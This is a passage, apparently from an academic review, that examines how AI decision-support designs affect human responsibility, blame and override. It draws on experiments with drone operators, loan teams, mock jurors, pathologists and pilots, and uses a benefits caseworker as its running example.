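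Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each student saw a series of rectangles representing items and judged from their length whether each item was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be longer. A system also classified each item and showed the result as a red or green light. Half the students had a harder task, because the lengths of the two kinds of item overlapped more. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right about 69 per cent of the time and another that was right about 87 per cent of the time. From the difficulty of the task and the accuracy of the system, Douer and Meyer calculated what share of the responsibility an ideally rational person would take, and compared it with the share the students took.

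In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was set to be far more cautious, so it missed almost no defects but flagged 65 per cent of the intact items.

| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
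| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | More accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Harder (second experiment) | More accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Harder (second experiment) | More accurate, but over-cautious | 73% | 85% |

The predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions, but students with the harder task took more than three times the predicted share when they used the more accurate system. They overestimated their own ability, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. A larger human share is therefore not always better, and an agency that set its caseworkers a target for it might get worse decisions.

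The students' sense of their contribution also followed the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94. This sense depended most on how good they thought the system was, and less on what they had actually contributed. Both correlations are based on only six averages. The second uses answers to questions about how much the students had relied on the system and whether they needed it, which is not the same as feeling to blame for a mistake.

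On a separate question closer to accountability, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a person aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, the average was 5.9 for the less accurate system. For the more accurate one, it was 5.0 among students with the easier task and 4.3 among those with the harder task. So they thought a person was less responsible when the system was more accurate, but even the lowest average was above the scale's midpoint of 4.

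### Counting options

Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice by comparing menus of options, without looking at what anyone chooses. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms:

1. Any two menus with only one option offer the same freedom, namely none.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

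Each axiom sounds reasonable, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts the options. Raz's man in the pit is one reason to doubt this ranking, and an odd result of the axioms is another. By the first axiom, a menu containing only "continue" offers the same freedom as one containing only "stop, with the letter on blue paper". By the third, the two menus still offer the same freedom after "stop, with the letter on white paper" is added to both. Under these axioms, a caseworker who can choose only the colour of the paper is therefore as free as one who can choose whether the claimant gets her money.

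The third axiom is the easiest to doubt, since an option adds little to a menu that already contains a nearly identical one. Amartya Sen objected more broadly that freedom also depends on how good the options are, so three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three excellent ones.

One way to repair the count is to leave out options that nobody could reasonably be expected to take. Braham and van Hees take this idea of an "eligible" option from writers on freedom, who point out that being able to cut off one's own ears adds nothing important to one's freedom. This would remove a "continue" button that would get the caseworker fired, but not the choice of paper, which is a reasonable option but makes no difference to the claimant. To leave out options like that as well, somebody would have to decide which differences matter to the claimant.

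Even a good count of available actions would measure autonomy better than it measures blame. If the caseworker could easily have continued the payment, the lack of a "refer" option on her menu does not make her less to blame for stopping it.

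## Experiments on how options affect felt and attributed responsibility

Researchers can easily vary the number of options a person has and ask her how responsible she feels, though that number is a poor guide to how much blame she deserves. They can also describe a decision to other people and ask them who was responsible. Both kinds of experiment measure opinions about responsibility, and those opinions may be mistaken.

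### A drone with one, two, four or six options

In the experiment closest to the disability case, reported in *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself. Near the end of each video, something went wrong, such as a strong wind or a failing battery, and a sound warned the participant that she would have to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. She had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

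A simulated AI system greyed out some of the actions. Depending on their group, participants could select one, two, four or all six. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the system always left it available. Participants with a single action therefore saved the drone whenever they clicked in these rounds. After each decision, participants explained their choice and then learned whether the drone had survived and, if not, why it had crashed.

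In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have at least one to answer questions about. Immediately afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. The test statistic implies a large effect, with the number of actions accounting for roughly a third of the variation in the ranked answers. Felt responsibility did not detectably differ among people with two, four or six actions. People with one action also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it, but for these two ratings the paper reports only that the four groups differed overall.

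In the 2024 paper, people with one action felt less autonomous than everyone else and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Both gaps grew over the ten rounds. People with one action also decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, and they found the task less demanding than people with four or six actions did. They were more accurate because the AI had already removed every wrong answer. Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy. The cause could run in either direction, since people who had just learned that they saved the drone may have felt more in charge.

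In the last round, people with six buttons had no more power to prevent the crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible for it. Felt responsibility followed the choice people appeared to have rather than their power to avoid the harm. People with one button were in version 1 of the disability case, and everyone else was in something like version 4, where the options look open but the outcome is fixed. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in the round they were asking about. The result seems to better support another of their points, that designers may be tempted to preserve a feeling of responsibility by offering pseudo-choices.

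This is not evidence against the principle of alternative possibilities. Some of the actions in the last round looked plausible, so participants with several buttons could easily have believed that a different one would have worked. The questions about causing the crash included the statement "I could have avoided crashing the drone." Somebody who accepts the principle and wrongly thinks she had an alternative will feel responsible. To test whether this belief matters, researchers could tell half the participants before the questionnaire that no action would have saved the drone.

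The groups also had different experiences before the last round. People with one button had followed the AI through nine rounds with almost no crashes, so when its only suggestion then failed, it was natural to blame the AI. The others had already lost more drones through their own mistakes and may have come to see a crash as their own fault. The experiment cannot separate the effect of these earlier rounds from the effect of the options in the last one.

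Participants with one action did not clearly shift responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in every group. Ratings of the system's responsibility differed between people with one action and people with six, though the paper's abstract reports no change. If people feel less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible, their judgments leave a responsibility gap, regardless of who was actually to blame.

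The experiment is limited because its participants were presumably not drone pilots or trained overseers, nothing real was at stake, and it measured responsibility with a single statement. In the nine rounds that had a right answer, the AI never removed it, whereas a real system would sometimes remove the option a caseworker needs. The 2026 paper is also slightly inconsistent about how often participants rejected every action. It lists 22, 11, 6 and 11 rejections in the four groups, a total of 50, but its discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. The 2,800 also matches the 280 people recruited, not the 274 analysed. On either count, participants rejected every action less than 2 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because doing nothing also crashed the drone.

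### Buttons, tones and the sense of agency

Psychologists have studied a more basic feeling, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. People may misreport this feeling, so some researchers measure it indirectly. If someone presses a button and hears a tone a moment later, she tends to perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and many think it is stronger when the sense of agency is stronger.

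Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, tested whether binding increases with the number of buttons people can choose from. Their 24 participants, aged 17 to 22, watched a clock whose hand went round every 2.5 seconds. They pressed a button whenever they liked, and whichever button they pressed, the same tone followed 200 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials they had to use one particular button, and in others they could choose among three or seven. They reported where the clock hand had been at the press or at the tone, and the researchers compared these judgements with judgements of presses and tones that occurred alone.

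Going by the average judgements of the 23 people analysed, the interval seemed to shrink by about 12 milliseconds with one button, 30 with three and 67 with seven. Only the difference between seven buttons and one was statistically significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. A later review, *Social Agency as a continuum*, therefore overstates the result when it describes a linear increase. Part of the pattern also comes from the comparison trials, in which no tone followed the press. The number of buttons affected when participants judged they had pressed more in these trials than in trials with a tone, where their judgements were almost identical.

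Binding does not require a choice of buttons. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* notes that the original study of the effect found it reliably with a single key. People with one key still decide when to press it, so they have some freedom even in the "no choice" condition.

Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, asked participants to rate how much control they felt, which Barlas and Obhi had not done. Participants pressed an arrow key, either on instruction or by choosing among two, three or four keys, and then saw an arrowhead that pointed at random in the same direction as the key or a different one. The number of options and the match between key and arrowhead each affected both binding and the ratings of control.

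This work is very different from a decision about someone's income, because a tone harms nobody. But choosing among the seven buttons is similar to choosing the paper for the claimant's letter, because the result is the same whichever one a person picks. The work is some evidence that options can strengthen a feeling of agency without giving anyone more influence over the outcome. The number of options had different effects in the two experiments. With the drone, going from one action to two was enough to change how responsible people felt, but Barlas and Obhi found no significant difference in overall binding between one button and three.

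### Sharing responsibility with an AI

If a decision goes wrong, other people's opinion of the caseworker may hurt her more than her own feelings do. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that observers blame people less if coercion, orders or a narrow role restricted their options. This finding fits the principle of alternative possibilities, and it fits Frankfurt's replacement equally well, because people who act under coercion or orders often do so only because they see no other way.

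Nyilasy and colleagues tested how people divide responsibility when nobody can tell which member of a team made a mistake. In four experiments with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team consisted of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. An internal investigation blamed the team for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify who had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the employee in question.

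| Experiment | Participants | Whose responsibility they judged | With an AI | With a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination | 302 | Their own | 48 | 41 |
| 2. False financial information | 602, shared with the next row | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | See above | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3. Loans that people could not afford | 296 | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| 4. Discrimination | 601, shared with the next row | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
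| 4. Discrimination | See above | Their own | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, the human got a larger share of the responsibility when the other member was an AI. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee and could have blamed the machine. In the second experiment, participants also judged the employee to have more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a colleague, and this difference accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. Feeling threatened by AI did not explain the effect in the third experiment, and neither did beliefs about the AI's mental abilities in the fourth.

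The slider makes these results harder to interpret because giving the AI less responsibility automatically gave the human more. Participants may have rated the human as more responsible only because they thought an AI is a poor candidate for blame. They also had no way to assign responsibility to the managers who set up the team or the company that built the system. In the drone experiment, by contrast, participants rated themselves, the system and its developer separately. The loan experiments were also hypothetical, used only one kind of workplace and were not preregistered, meaning the researchers did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance.

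Nyilasy and colleagues think that participants should have split the responsibility equally, since they had no reason to single out either member. That is a fair assumption for two employees, but not for an employee and an AI. If Laitinen and Sahlgren are right that an AI system cannot be accountable, the AI should get none of the blame. The employee should not automatically get all of it, because she may have done nothing wrong.

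The stories did not describe a human with restricted options, which is the detail that matters most for the caseworker. Participants seem to have assumed that the employee had more freedom than the AI. In version 1 that assumption would be false, but an outsider who knew only that a caseworker and a computer had handled the claim might still make it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when procedures restrict the human's options.

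### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

Researchers have used medical cases to ask how people judge someone who clearly could have followed or rejected the advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story based on an example from Price, Gerke and Cohen. In the story, an AI system advises a physician to give a woman with ovarian cancer either the usual dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient.

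Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians are relevant because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint, while American courts usually leave the question to a jury. Participants imagined themselves as jurors or experts and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision. The table gives the averages. (The paper prints the physicians' figure for accepting unusual advice as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

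| The AI's advice and the physician's response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's recommendation. American adults rated a physician who gave the usual dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. For the unusual dose, the ratings were 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. Disagreeing with the AI therefore lowered a physician's rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose she gave. German physicians were especially willing to accept an unusual dose if the AI had recommended it, but the recommendation made no significant difference to German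 laypeople's view of that dose.

Price, Gerke and Cohen had expected the law to make physicians wary of unusual advice. In this experiment, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting such advice about equally reasonable, although the physician sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Participants judged overriding the AI less reasonable mainly when it had recommended the usual treatment. Even then, the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant did not consider the decision clearly unreasonable. The experiment used one story about one disease, and the researchers excluded more than four in ten participants because they failed attention checks or did not finish.

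Other studies asked people whether a radiologist had met her duty of care, which is closer to a verdict. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), she was more likely to be blamed if an AI system had detected it, and Bernstein warned that missing something an AI finds could be legally worse than missing it with no AI involved. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, when the radiologist missed a brain bleed, 72.9 per cent of participants sided against her if the AI had caught it, compared with 50.0 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent.

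Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes reduced this tendency, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This is reasonable because a warning from a system that often raises false alarms gives a radiologist less reason to change her mind, and so a better excuse for ignoring it. The same information could help a caseworker if her agency recorded how often the AI's recommendations were wrong and let her use that record in her defence.

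*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 experiment for which Bernstein was also the corresponding author, tested whether the order in which a radiologist does her work affects whether jurors find her at fault. Nearly 300 mock jurors each read one of two versions of a story in which an AI system correctly flags a scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient receives a blood-thinning drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looks at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she looks at it both before and after seeing the result. About 75 per cent of jurors found her at fault in the first version and 53 per cent in the second, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

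In both versions, the radiologist had the same options at the end, made the same mistake and caused the same harm. Jurors may have seen the first reading as a sign that she had used her own judgement. The first reading is relevant to blame if it shows that she took more care, but one could also argue that it gave her more opportunity to notice the bleed, so her mistake was worse. The experiment tested only an AI that was right, and AJMC (2026) notes that reading the scan twice might not protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

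### Opinions about responsibility as evidence

A survey cannot establish whether someone deserves blame, because people can be wrong about who is responsible. In the last round of the drone experiment, people with several buttons felt more responsible than people with one, but feeling responsible did not give them any power they lacked. Whether any of them deserved blame would depend on other things, such as whether they had paid attention. Feeling blameless is not an excuse by itself either. A caseworker who disliked a claimant and was pleased to find that only "stop" worked might feel no responsibility, but Frankfurt would still hold her responsible.

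Popular opinion could still have some bearing on the philosophical dispute. Frankfurt's argument relies on the reaction that Jones is responsible, and his opponents rely on the reaction that a person with no alternative has an excuse. A philosopher whose reaction hardly anyone shared would have to explain why. But people's opinions are useful here only if they understood the case and accepted that the person had no alternative. The drone experiment did not establish that participants had done so, and the stories about loans and doctors were not designed to.

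Opinions matter more directly for legal liability, because an American jury decides whether a physician took reasonable care. Evidence about how jurors think so helps estimate her chance of losing in court. This evidence is imperfect because mock jurors read a short story and answer alone, while real jurors hear competing experts and have to reach a verdict together. Real jurors also learn about an override only after a patient has been harmed, and never hear about the overrides that prevented harm. A hospital that wants physicians to override bad AI advice may therefore have to protect them from a penalty that jurors would impose in good faith.

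## Designs for AI decision support and what tests of them found

Designers can influence a decision before it does any harm, because they control which options a person sees and what she learns about each. The most common kind of AI decision support recommends one option and leaves the others available. Some newer systems remove low-scoring options, while others keep every option and recommend none.

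### One recommendation

In a flight-simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, pilots faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75 per cent of the pilots followed this advice, although their instruments contradicted it, while 25 per cent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

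This is a classic example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite available evidence that it is wrong. The bias can also lead people to do nothing, as when a pilot doesn't correct a drift in altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the caseworker's mistake automation bias if nothing in the file contradicted the wrong recommendation, or if she had too many files to check this one.

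Researchers distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person looks at it but follows the system anyway. Lyell and colleagues found signs of the weak form in 2017, when 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated support system. In simpler cases, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3 per cent and errors of commission by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

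A 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues comes closer to the strong form. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without an AI system. They made 560 estimates with the AI's help, and in 67 of these they dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, or about 7 per cent of the 560. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, but it did make them larger.

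The 7 per cent is a share of all the experts' estimates, whether the AI was right or wrong, whereas the pilots' 75 per cent comes from a situation in which the checklist was wrong. The two figures therefore don't show that these experts were less biased than the pilots of 1992. The more worrying result is that when the experts changed their minds, they were wrong to do so more than half the time.

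Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive if it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however confident or unsure the person feels. This is their reply to the possible objection that the experts were being reasonable, since someone who is unsure of her own estimate should often defer to a good system. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but accepts the system's "high-risk" label, even though he knows that the system learned from data with too few people who, like this applicant, have irregular incomes. He is at fault because he had a specific reason to doubt the label. The pathologists are less clearly at fault, because a change of mind counted as bias in the experiment only if the AI was wrong, which they could not know at the time.

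The distinction matters for accountability. Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence. In the strong form, a person looks at the evidence but then ignores it only because the system is usually right. They argue that this reason is not good enough when the stakes are high, because organisations keep a person in the process to consider the individual case.

Adding an explanation to the recommendation does not reliably help, and in some studies it made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Encouraging people to override the system more often would not solve the problem either, because people can also be too quick to reject advice. Research on algorithm aversion has found that people who have seen a system make a mistake reject its advice even when the system is more accurate than they are.

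### Removing the worst options

With a single recommendation, a person has to work out when to trust the system, and people do this badly. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, avoid the problem by having the system remove some options and making the person choose from the rest. Their rule has three steps:

1. The system gives every available action a score.
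2. It rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
3. It keeps every action whose rescaled score is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1.

The full rule also gives every action except the best a small random bonus, which this example omits. Suppose a system scores the caseworker's four options in the disability case. To rescale a score, it subtracts 10, the lowest score, and divides by 50, the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

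| Option | Score | Rescaled score | Available if ε = 0.1 | Available if ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce | 57 | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| Refer | 30 | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| Continue | 10 | 0.00 | No | No |

If ε is 0, only the top action remains, so the system in effect decides. If ε is 1, the person can choose any action. The lowest-scoring action always gets a rescaled score of 0, so any ε below 1 removes it. In the disability case, that action is "continue", which is the right choice.

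Straitouri and colleagues find the best ε by letting people make decisions under different values and comparing the results. Because of the random bonus, a small change in ε can change the average result only slightly, so they don't need to test every value. Their algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half. It then discards any interval that did clearly worse than the best one, halves those that remain and repeats. In principle, the best ε does at least as well on average as the person alone or the AI alone, because the range includes both of those cases.

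Researchers tested the system on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the fire spread at random from the others. The system faded the tiles it had ruled out, and players could not select them. With the best value of ε, players did 29.65 per cent better than people who chose freely and 2.31 per cent better than the AI playing alone.

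The game counted tiles that caught fire as losses, so the first figure means that players lost roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles. By the same measure, the AI alone would have cut losses by about 28 per cent, so nearly all the improvement over unaided players came from the AI. The small extra gain still matters, because people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues reported the result for the best of more than 40 values of ε, which probably overstates the system's benefit a little. However, the difference from the AI alone was also statistically significant for values between 0.08 and 0.12.

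The design that performed best also prevented people from overriding the AI. With an ε of about 0.1, the caseworker in the example could stop or reduce the payment but could not continue it. The AI in the drone experiment always left the right action available when there was one. The AI in the fire game probably ruled out the best tile occasionally, but players still did better on average. An agency using such a system might therefore make fewer mistakes overall but be unable to correct some of them. Those mistakes would probably affect claimants with unusual circumstances, whom the system is most likely to score inaccurately.

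A high-risk system of this kind would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to disregard or override its output. A button that restores the missing options would be one compromise, but the caseworker would again have to judge when to trust the system, which the design was meant to avoid. The fire game had no such button, so its results don't show how much of the improvement would remain with one. Without the button, whoever set ε is accountable for the missing options.

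Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their method on only one toy game, and that high-stakes uses would need a method that also considers safety and fairness. Their method maximises an average, so small gains to many claimants can offset a large loss to one.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a design called evaluative AI, which presents options without recommending one. He compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most AI decision support resembles Bluster, and Miller wants it to resemble Prudence.

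In the disability case, the caseworker might start with the hypothesis that the claimant still qualifies. The system would show her a recent hospital letter that supports this and a late form that counts against it. She could then ask for the evidence for and against the hypothesis that he no longer qualifies. An ordinary explanation would have given her only the case for the system's own conclusion. Miller argues that his design suits how experts think, because they tend to form a few likely hypotheses by intuition and then look for evidence on each. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, so it may not suit a caseworker who has many files to review in a short time.

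Miller's paper proposes the design but does not test it. When he asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, all but three chose Prudence, but this does not show that they would make better decisions with her help. Koon (2025) makes a similar proposal in *A Beautiful Mind*, also without testing it. He wants tools to be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they help people reason but leave the conclusion to them, and "directable", meaning that people decide where and when the tools contribute.

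An experiment with airline pilots tested a closely related idea. Pilots sometimes have to choose another airport because of a technical fault, a sick passenger or a closed runway. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots three such problems in a flight simulator. Every pilot could see a table of nearby airports and choose any of them, but the pilots worked in four groups of eight with different kinds of support:

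- no AI, just the table;
- recommendations, with up to three airports marked as the best once the emergency began;
- continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but recommended none;
- continuous support during normal flight, followed by recommendations in the emergency.

In the third problem, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, a sensible choice except that many other planes would be diverting there too. The system did not account for traffic, so the problem tested whether pilots would think of it themselves.

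| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved in the first problem, an engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The recommendations left every airport available but seem to have narrowed what the pilots thought about. The two pilots in the recommendations group who did consider traffic had both ignored the recommendations and started with their own ideas. With such small groups, only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant. The results therefore do not establish that continuous support is safer than a recommendation, and pilots with either kind of support did worse than those without AI. Zhang and colleagues also designed the problem so that the recommendation would be poor. In the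 second problem, a passenger's heart attack over the sea, nearly every pilot, including those without AI, chose the airport that the system favoured.

The system still influenced pilots without making a recommendation. It marked slightly wet runways in red, and the colour put several pilots off even though they knew the runways were safe. One admitted that he looked at Hanover partly because of the colour. Pilots who saw no highlights barely mentioned the wet runways. A benefits system that marked every late form in red could similarly push the caseworker towards "stop" without recommending it.

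Of the 32 pilots, 17 found the recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, though some thought the highlights needed to make more sense. They most valued having all the information in one place, which 30 mentioned and which required no AI.

The time savings are evidence that people can think for themselves without giving up speed. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They had already worked out where they would land if something went wrong, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots who saw the recommendation first had to check it from scratch.

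### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, keeps the recommendation but delays it. The system might ask the person for her own decision first, or make her wait before it shows its answer. Miller reports that when Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021, people relied slightly less on wrong recommendations, but their overall performance did not improve significantly. Participants liked these designs least, probably because they demanded more effort.

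Several of the pilots suggested the same measure. One compared it to the rule of good cockpit teamwork that a captain should ask for the first officer's choice of airport before giving his own, because otherwise the first officer will probably agree with him.

But a person who forms a view first may still abandon it when she should keep it. Rosbach's pathologists had made their own assessments and still gave up 38 that were better than the AI's. Deciding first makes the person look at the evidence, so it may help mainly against weak automation bias and less against the strong form. The mock jurors who were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice may therefore have given the first reading too much credit. Zhang and colleagues also note that the person gets no help from the system while she forms her first view, when she may need it most.

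### Giving people grounds to doubt

A caseworker who is always suspicious will waste time on good recommendations, so it would help her to know which ones to question. Radiologists can see that an image will be poor if a patient breathes at the wrong moment, and they can pause the scan. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that AI systems seldom give such warning signs and can be wrong while reporting high confidence.

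They propose adding "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt the output. One kind casts doubt on the system's reliability. It could warn the caseworker, for example, that this claimant's circumstances are very different from the cases the system learned from. The other kind supports a different conclusion. NarxCare, a system American doctors use to estimate whether a patient is misusing opioids, examines the patient's prescription record, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet had prescribed some of the drugs would give the doctor a reason to distrust a high score.

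Buijsman and colleagues concede that defeaters still need empirical support. A warning about unusual cases would also miss errors in cases that look ordinary, as the claimant's file might if the system had left out a hospital letter. If warnings appeared on most files, caseworkers would probably learn to ignore them.

Defeaters are one way to achieve operator contestability, which is the ability of a system's user to challenge its output rather than only accept or reject it. Most discussion of contesting AI decisions concerns the people they affect. But the caseworker needs something similar, because an override is easier to defend if she can say what was wrong with the recommendation. Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, argues that contesting a decision is meaningful only if each side can give explanations that the other can understand.

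Some pilots in Zhang's experiment had a limited way to challenge the system. They could edit the criteria behind its recommendations, such as how much fuel the plane should have left on arrival. When the system did not recommend the airport they preferred, a few of them relaxed criteria they thought unimportant to see whether the recommendation would change. One pilot could not get the system to recommend his choice and took this as a reason to reconsider. The feature is useful because it can reveal a real disagreement, but there is a risk that users will adjust the criteria until the system recommends what they already wanted to do.

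Buijsman and colleagues prefer, where possible, designs that don't require people to correct an AI. They cite a study in which consultants who edited a language model's draft report solved problems 23 per cent less well than those who wrote their own. They contrast this with a 2023 breast-screening trial by Dembrower and colleagues, in which a radiologist and an AI system examined each case independently, and the hospital did further tests if either found something suspicious. This arrangement detected more cancers with less work than the usual two radiologists. The radiologist never had to override the AI, because her finding counted whatever the AI found. A benefits agency could copy this by continuing a payment unless both the caseworker and the system independently concluded that it should stop.

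### Who writes the menu

Even a system that recommends nothing influences the decision if it chooses the options. Michael gives the example of a system that helps a civil servant to decide how often to collect a neighbourhood's rubbish. It offers three options, each with an argument:

- twice a week, because that is the standard service;
- three times a week, because the neighbourhood produces more rubbish than most;
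- once a week, because residents are behind with their fees.

The civil servant makes the final decision, but the system has already selected these options and arguments for her. If it had left out the third option, or supported it with a weaker argument, she might never have considered cutting the service to people who owe money. The same objection applies to Miller's evaluative AI because the software still selects the evidence, although the person can propose her own hypotheses.

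The objection is right, but it applies to any list, with or without AI, because the options have to appear in some order. In the pilots' first problem, five of the eight who had no AI considered the first few airports in the table, which was sorted by travel time. It is fairer to ask that people be able to add options and look beyond the list, as Koon's "directable" tools would allow. The pilots also asked for this. For instance, they suggested a way to search for airports that were not in the table.

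In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) raises a deeper objection about choices that shape a person's life. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for a choice that changes the person making it, cannot be undone, and is made with knowledge of the life being given up. She contrasted it with drifting into a future through habit or circumstance. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting. Someone who follows a system's ranked list of careers may have plenty of options and feel no pressure, yet never ask why those careers are on the list or whether she shares the system's idea of success.

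This differs from a pseudo-choice in that every career on the list might pass all four tests of an effective alternative and the choice could still, on Ji's view, be an illusion. Adding options would not help, because the person choosing would still lack the ability to form and revise their own aims. Ji therefore wants systems to disclose how little they can predict, to fit people's actual circumstances, and to help repair the damage when they have steered someone away from a better path.

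It is hard to say when the illusion is present, which weakens the argument. Parents, teachers and job advertisements also influence what people want, but following their advice does not usually make a choice less free. Ji replies in part that AI systems can hide the uncertainty of a choice behind a score, but a confident careers adviser can do much the same. The objection also matters less for the caseworker than for the claimant, because the caseworker is trying to apply the rules correctly, while a claimant who picks a retraining course from a list may be deciding what to do with the rest of her working life.

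### What each design secures

Judged by the four tests of an effective alternative, most of the designs improve what a person knows, but few affect what happens after she decides.

| Design | Can she select another option? | What does she know about it? | What does departing cost her? | Does her choice take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Yes | Often little | The effort of building a case against the advice | Not secured |
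| Narrowed options | Only if it scored well | She can see what is missing but cannot use it | Nothing extra among the options left | Yes in the game, but only within the limits |
| Evaluative AI | Yes | The evidence for and against it | Less effort to examine it, but more time than accepting advice | Not secured |
| Continuous support | Yes | Its possible problems, before an emergency | Less time when the emergency comes | Not secured |
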